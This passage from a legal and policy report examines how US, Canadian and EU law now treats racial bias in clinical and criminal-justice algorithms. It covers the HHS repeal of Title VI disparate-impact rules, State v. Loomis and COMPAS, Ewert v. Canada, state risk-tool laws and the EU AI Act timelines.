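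In Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI regulations that those cases rely on. The Department of Justice repealed its own regulations of this kind on December 10, 2025. Those regulations covered only organisations that the department funds, so the change HHS announced on July 23, 2026 mattered most for hospitals. Both departments acted without first inviting public comment, and their changes took effect immediately.

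*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, lists the provisions HHS removed. HHS deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, the passage that applied most directly to biased algorithms. It also deleted provisions that required organisations to make up for their own past discrimination and allowed them to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

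The government's main reason is that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department relies on *Sandoval*, in which the Supreme Court called this point "beyond dispute" and said the regulations forbade conduct that the law permits. The department adds that, since *Loper Bright* (2024), agencies cannot interpret a law more broadly than its single best meaning.

The department also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations towards discrimination, because avoiding liability requires them to check their results by race and may lead them to change decisions to even out those results, which the Constitution generally forbids. HHS's civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said the department would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

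In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, health law professor Sara Rosenbaum (2026) accuses the Justice Department of misrepresenting the law. Title VI bans "discrimination" without using the word "intentional". Officials wrote the first regulations right after Congress passed the law, so Rosenbaum considers them good evidence of what Congress meant. *Sandoval* also did not strike down the regulations. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* adds that communities had used the regulations to challenge reduced access to care and harmful delays without having to prove intent.

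Rosenbaum is right about Title VI's wording, but the government is more convincing about how the Supreme Court reads it, because the court has tied Title VI to the Constitution's ban on intentional discrimination since 1978. The critics' stronger point is that Title VI also requires agencies to write rules to "effectuate" the ban, and such rules might reasonably go further than the ban itself. In *Sandoval*, the court assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid.

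The argument about racial balancing is weaker for clinical algorithms than for hiring or admissions. The makers of Impact Pro and the researchers removed most of its bias by changing the outcome it was trained to predict, without giving the model anyone's race. They needed racial data to find the bias, but the corrected model applied the same formula to every patient. A hospital worried about liability could take the same approach.

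It is unclear how much enforcement the repeal ended. The Justice Department describes its own use of the disparate-impact rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and it does not track how many concerned only disparate impact. Rosenbaum replies that the rules worked mainly by shaping everyday decisions, such as where to put clinics and whether to provide interpreters. The department concedes that the repeal may leave some problems unaddressed.

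### What is left of a claim against a biased algorithm

The table shows how federal law now treats two kinds of tool.

| Legal basis | Formula that adjusts for race | Score without race that has unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to identify the tool and reduce risk (92.210) | Applies | Applies only if the tool uses another protected trait, such as age |
| Ban on intentional discrimination | Possible claim, because the formula uses race | Needs evidence of a discriminatory purpose |
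| Disparate impact under Title VI | Ended in July 2026 | Ended in July 2026 |
| Disparate impact under Section 1557 | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The main open question is whether Section 1557 still covers disparate impact. LeadingAge points out that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. But the 2024 rule defines some of what Section 1557 forbids by referring to those regulations, so when HHS deleted their ban on discriminatory effects, it also removed that ban from the prohibitions the 2024 rule borrows. Under the 2024 rule, however, the specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban on discrimination, so a patient could argue that the general ban still covers unintended effects. A court might reject that argument because Section 1557 borrows its enforcement mechanisms from older laws, including Title VI for race,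 and *Sandoval* might limit private lawsuits under Section 1557 too.

The alternative is to prove intent. Both departments say they will still use statistics on unequal results as evidence, but a gap alone is rarely enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If a hospital learns that its score underrates Black patients but keeps it because a replacement would cost too much, it has acted in spite of the harm. Its knowledge would help a claimant but probably would not prove intent.

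Using race in a formula carries more legal risk, even if it helps the group concerned. In the diabetes example, adding race to a risk model corrected its underestimate of Asian patients' risk. The 2024 rule allows tools that address health disparities, but only if using them is not itself discriminatory. The Justice Department holds that deliberate use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is the most demanding test in constitutional law. A hospital that wants the more accurate model would therefore need strong evidence that nothing else works as well.

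Corrections for past bias could raise the same problem. The kidney transplant network gave extra waiting time only to Black candidates, because the old formula had delayed only them. That policy is easier to defend than a general preference because it undoes a specific, measurable harm. But HHS regulations no longer require organisations to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, so future corrections would have less regulatory support.

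HHS still enforces Section 1557 against race discrimination. In September 2026, it announced that it had found violations of both Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions at Duke University's medical school (HHS, 2026). That case did not involve a clinical algorithm.

### The 31 facts about predictive tools

A hospital can reduce a tool's risks only if it knows something about how the tool works. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 facts, known as source attributes, about that tool.

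Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the required disclosures, which covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer tested it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so. In 2024, HHS expected these disclosures to "work in tandem" with 92.210, because a hospital could use them to learn whether a tool relied on race.

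The disclosures went to the software's users, not to patients, and covered tools that came with certified software, but not every tool a hospital might buy elsewhere. They described a tool without setting any standard for how fair it had to be. Still, a buyer who read that a model was trained to predict spending could have asked whether it was a good way to find the sickest patients.

On October 26, 2026, ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the 31 disclosures and the risk management requirement. It also removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, on December 27, with some parts following on January 1, 2027.

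ONC argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give buyers more choice. It also wants to refocus the programme on modern standards for exchanging data between systems. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the whole rule is projected to save $1.55 billion, but this total does not show what the AI disclosures cost.

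The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, was still studying the text of HTI-5 but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and held back some proposals that worried it. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final version is considerably narrower than the one ONC proposed in December 2025.

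HHS's own reasoning in 2024 provides an argument against removing the disclosures. When doctors worried about being blamed for tools they did not understand, HHS told them that developers would have to supply the information. Without the disclosures, doctors keep their duties under 92.210 but lose their guaranteed source of that information. HHS also conceded in 2024 that developers did not ordinarily share details such as training data with hospitals.

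Hospitals can still demand these facts in their contracts, and could start with Runquist's sample terms for vendors. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to insist, but a small rural hospital probably does not, and it is also less likely to have staff who can test a model. Under 92.210, what HHS expects of a hospital depends partly on what the developer has told it, so HHS may, perversely, expect less of a hospital whose vendor discloses less.

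### State measures and enforcement

States can go further than federal law, and California has done so. In August 2022 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the heads of 30 hospitals to ask which decision tools they used and how they checked them for racial bias. In January 2025 his office warned hospitals, insurers and AI vendors that the state's existing civil rights and consumer laws apply to AI in health care. California bans practices with a discriminatory effect in programmes that receive state money, and people can sue to enforce that ban, so a patient there may have a disparate-impact claim that no longer exists under Title VI.

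Two California laws on health AI took effect in January 2025. The Physicians Make Decisions Act covers software that health insurers use to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The other law requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read it first.

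Since September 2025, Texas has required health professionals who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the AI's output. Laws that rely on human review may not reduce bias much, since biased advice made the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment much less accurate. Broader state AI laws and the EU AI Act can also apply to medical tools.

There has been little enforcement against racial bias in clinical algorithms, and no well-known case of HHS penalising a hospital for it under 92.210. New York's regulators demanded answers about Impact Pro in 2019, but that was not a penalty. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospitals, but the dispute was over the company's claims about its product's accuracy.

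The closest federal precedent comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when HHS investigated states' guidelines for rationing treatment. Some of these used flowcharts or scores that could give disabled or older patients the lowest priority. HHS examined each guideline separately and helped six states revise the parts at issue. Those cases were mainly about disability and age, but HHS cited them in 2024 as a model for handling complaints under 92.210.

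## What limits do court rulings, state laws and the EU AI Act set?

The best-known US ruling on court risk scores lets judges consider them at sentencing if they come with written warnings, including one about race. Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2018, holding that the federal prison service had broken the law by using tools it had not shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. Some US states require courts to test their tools or publish how they work. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules for both courts and hospitals, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of them until December 2027 for justice tools and August 2028 for medical devices.

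### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report attached to his presentence report rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

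Loomis argued on three grounds that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis's first claim was that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that the score was wrong. This answers only part of his complaint, because he did not know how much weight the formula gave each answer. The report listed 12 earlier arrests. If the true number had been 10, he could have proved the mistake but could not have shown whether it changed his score.

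He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other evidence. Wisconsin's own guidance for staff warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

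Finally, Loomis objected to the use of gender in the scores. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The ruling does restrict what judges may do. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

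- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
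- its makers developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The third warning is the closest the court came to ruling on race. The court cited ProPublica's investigation, published seven weeks earlier, and noted that Northpointe disputed the findings, but said it was in no position to judge the research. Loomis had not claimed racial discrimination. He later raised race when he asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but that court declined in June 2017. The case therefore did not settle whether a racial gap in COMPAS's errors violates the Constitution.

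### Do the warnings help?

Loomis's sentencing gives some reason for doubt. His presentence report already told the judge that scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, yet the judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence largely because the judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Most judges could say this about most sentences, and a defendant would struggle to disprove it.

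Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued more specifically that a written warning gives judges neither a measure of how serious the problems are nor the means to find out. For example, a judge who reads the warning about race next to a score of 8 cannot tell whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4. The Broward County data would not help much, since different measures support different conclusions.

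Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis* but wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also pointed out that her court had struggled to understand COMPAS. It had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining the tool, and the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the company equivant, takes a more positive view, presenting the decision as a unanimous ruling that the state can continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. That is accurate, though Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the score but not rely on it, a distinction that may be hard to make in practice.

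### Why constitutional claims about race are hard to win

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause forbids states to discriminate by race, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the US Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose. In that case, Black applicants to the Washington, DC, police failed a written test far more often than white applicants, and the court held that this alone did not make the test unconstitutional.

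The court applied the same principle to criminal sentences in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A study of Georgia murder cases, which adjusted for many other factors, had found that people charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The court assumed that the study was valid but upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

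A defendant who challenged COMPAS with ProPublica's error rates would face the same obstacle. The rates differ between groups, but that doesn't show that Northpointe designed the score, or that Broward County adopted it, to harm Black defendants. The government can also no longer challenge such differences under the Justice Department's Title VI rules.

Using race openly to correct a score would require a compelling reason in court, and proof that no race-neutral alternative exists. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Duane Buck had been sentenced to death in Texas after a psychologist told the jury that being Black made a person statistically more likely to be violent. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck and said that a state could not constitutionally argue that someone was dangerous because of his race.

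A correction might be made for a better reason, but it would still change people's scores because of their race. If PATTERN's general scale took race into account, a Native American man could move from low to medium risk while a white man with an identical record stayed at low risk. The Native American man would then find it harder to use his credits towards early release.

Better accuracy would probably not be enough to justify using race in a risk assessment tool. The Wisconsin court accepted accuracy as a reason for using gender, but it was ruling only on a due process claim. Loomis's lawyers had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics showing that young men were more likely to drink and drive, but the court held that such generalisations did not justify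 the rule, and it applies a stricter test to race than to sex.

Developers therefore have more legal freedom to change the label, the inputs or the threshold for everyone. For example, the simulated New York rule that combined risk with the type of charge nearly removed the racial gap in detention without using race.

### Canada's duty to test the tools

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The federal prison service used five tools to assess his risk of reoffending and violence, and he argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges agreed that the service had broken the law. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, notes that the tools' results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

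Ewert won under an ordinary statute, which requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. He did not have to prove that the tools overstated Indigenous people's risk, because the service knew of credible concerns that they might and had a duty to investigate. The judges also relied on a provision requiring prison policies to respond to the needs of Indigenous people, which they interpreted as a way to address systemic discrimination.

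The court did not find that the tools were biased. Ewert's claims that they violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality failed because he lacked evidence of how they affected Indigenous prisoners. He won on the claim where the prison service had to show that it had checked its tools, so the outcome depended largely on who had to produce the evidence.

The service had to review the tools or stop using them, as meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service had already closed Ewert's complaint in 2005 by promising to review its assessment tools, and two courts relied on that promise when they dismissed his case in 2007. The service never completed the research.

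Racial gaps in Canadian prisons continued after the ruling. In 2022 Canada's auditor general reported that the service placed Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men. Staff used a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, to help make those placements, so the audit does not measure the effect of *Ewert*. But it suggests that a ruling about five tools was too narrow to change how the prisons classified people.

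### What US states require

Most of the state laws listed in the Wisconsin court's *Loomis* decision encouraged the use of risk tools. Kentucky told judges to consider the results at sentencing, and Ohio told its prisons department to choose a single validated tool. But a validated tool can still make errors that affect racial groups unequally.

Three laws passed in 2019 deal more directly with secrecy and bias. All three cover tools used before trial.

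| | Idaho | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Not required | At least every three years | Required, and repeated regularly |
| Openness | Public access to the data and documents used to build and validate the tool | Public list of items and weights, and validation studies | Public access to the blank form and validation records |
| Racial bias | No requirement | Validation must measure it | Results must be free from discrimination |

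Idaho's law contains the protections that would have most helped a defendant in Loomis's position, but it applies to bail and would not have covered his sentencing. It entitles defendants to see every calculation behind their own score and stops developers from using trade secrets to withhold evidence in a criminal case, though a formula can still be biased when it is open.

California requires agencies to measure racial bias but sets no maximum acceptable gap. New York's rule is worded more strictly but does not define discrimination, so a tool like COMPAS could pass or fail depending on which fairness measure a court chose.

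States also differ in how they protect human judgement. In Wisconsin, judges must explain what supports a sentence apart from the risk score. New Jersey's bail law instead requires judges to explain why they depart from the recommendation that comes with a risk assessment. Both states leave the decision to a judge, but New Jersey's rule makes it easier to follow the tool than to override it.

In a November 2020 referendum, 56% of California voters rejected a 2018 state law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk assessments. The result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of algorithms. The bail industry campaigned against the law to protect its business, while some civil rights groups opposed it because they thought the tools would entrench racial bias. After the vote, counties could still use the tools they already had.

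### The EU ban on predicting crime from profiling

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. For example, the Act bans a system that predicts crime using only a person's nationality, address and debts.

The ban is narrow because it allows a system to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. *Law Enforcement*, a set of examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines, treats a conviction, or detention on suspicion of an offence, as such a fact. Tools that score people after arrest, such as COMPAS and the PSA, would therefore be lawful.

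This exception does little to address bias in arrest records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, more of its members will have the "verifiable fact" that makes scoring them legal. The ban also doesn't cover systems that predict where crime will happen without identifying individuals. Police can use these systems to send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, which can add to the arrest records used in later scores.

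### Which tools count as high-risk

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but attaches conditions to them. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include those that criminal courts, probation officers or prisons use to estimate the chance of reoffending. Developers can avoid high-risk status for some minor tools, such as software that checks whether a probation form is complete, but not for systems that profile people. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also classifies software that drafts a judge's reasoning as high-risk, but not software that only transcribes hearings.

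Medical AI usually counts as high-risk under a different rule, which covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device rules require such an assessment for most diagnostic software, so the rule would cover many image classifiers that read scans or photographs of skin. The Act separately lists systems for sorting emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A score like Impact Pro might fall into the last category if a European public hospital used it to choose patients for extra care.

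The EU AI Act may not cover simple formulas, such as the PSA's points table or an equation for kidney function, although simple tools have caused many of the documented problems in both fields. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission's guidance excludes some basic statistical methods.

### Duties on data and human oversight

Developers of high-risk systems will have to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. They would find it hard to show that a skin classifier trained almost entirely on images of light skin meets this requirement. They will also have to look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

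The Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. That could expose the problem with Impact Pro, because its developer would have to state that it used cost to represent the need for care. The developer of a court tool would likewise have to state whether its label measured crime or arrest. The Act does not forbid using cost or arrest as a proxy, and it does not specify whether tools should have equal error rates or be calibrated.

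Developers must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too much on the output, and override it. Hospitals and courts will have to assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. Oversight is probably a weaker protection than the duties on data, because clinicians in experiments often followed biased advice.

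### Using racial data to find bias

Checking for racial bias requires data on people's race, which EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended the exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI.

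A hospital can now test a classifier on its own patients instead of relying on the developer's figures, which matters because a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. But the hospital may use racial data only if it cannot find the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the racial data, not share the data with anyone, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deleting them could make it harder to check later whether the bias has returned.

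The EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to limit the permission clearly and allow its use only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text includes a test of strict necessity. It also states that the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so a hospital can leave that work to the developer.

### What applies now

The July 2026 regulation changed the timetable because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

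| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, already applies |
| Wider permission to use racial data | None | Already applies |
| Duties for high-risk justice tools and emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

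Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but about a year after the ban took effect none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Organisations must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though under the 2026 regulation they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product rules protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can limit the Act's requirements in those areas, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Device rules concentrate on safety and performance, so the outcome will depend largely on whether the Commission treats a check of average accuracy as equivalent to a check for racial bias.

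Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A developer that has sold even one unit of a model before the new duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged scan reader in 2030 that had never gone through the Act's bias checks. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. That deadline would apply, for example, to RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict violence and reoffending, if it meets the Act's definition of AI.
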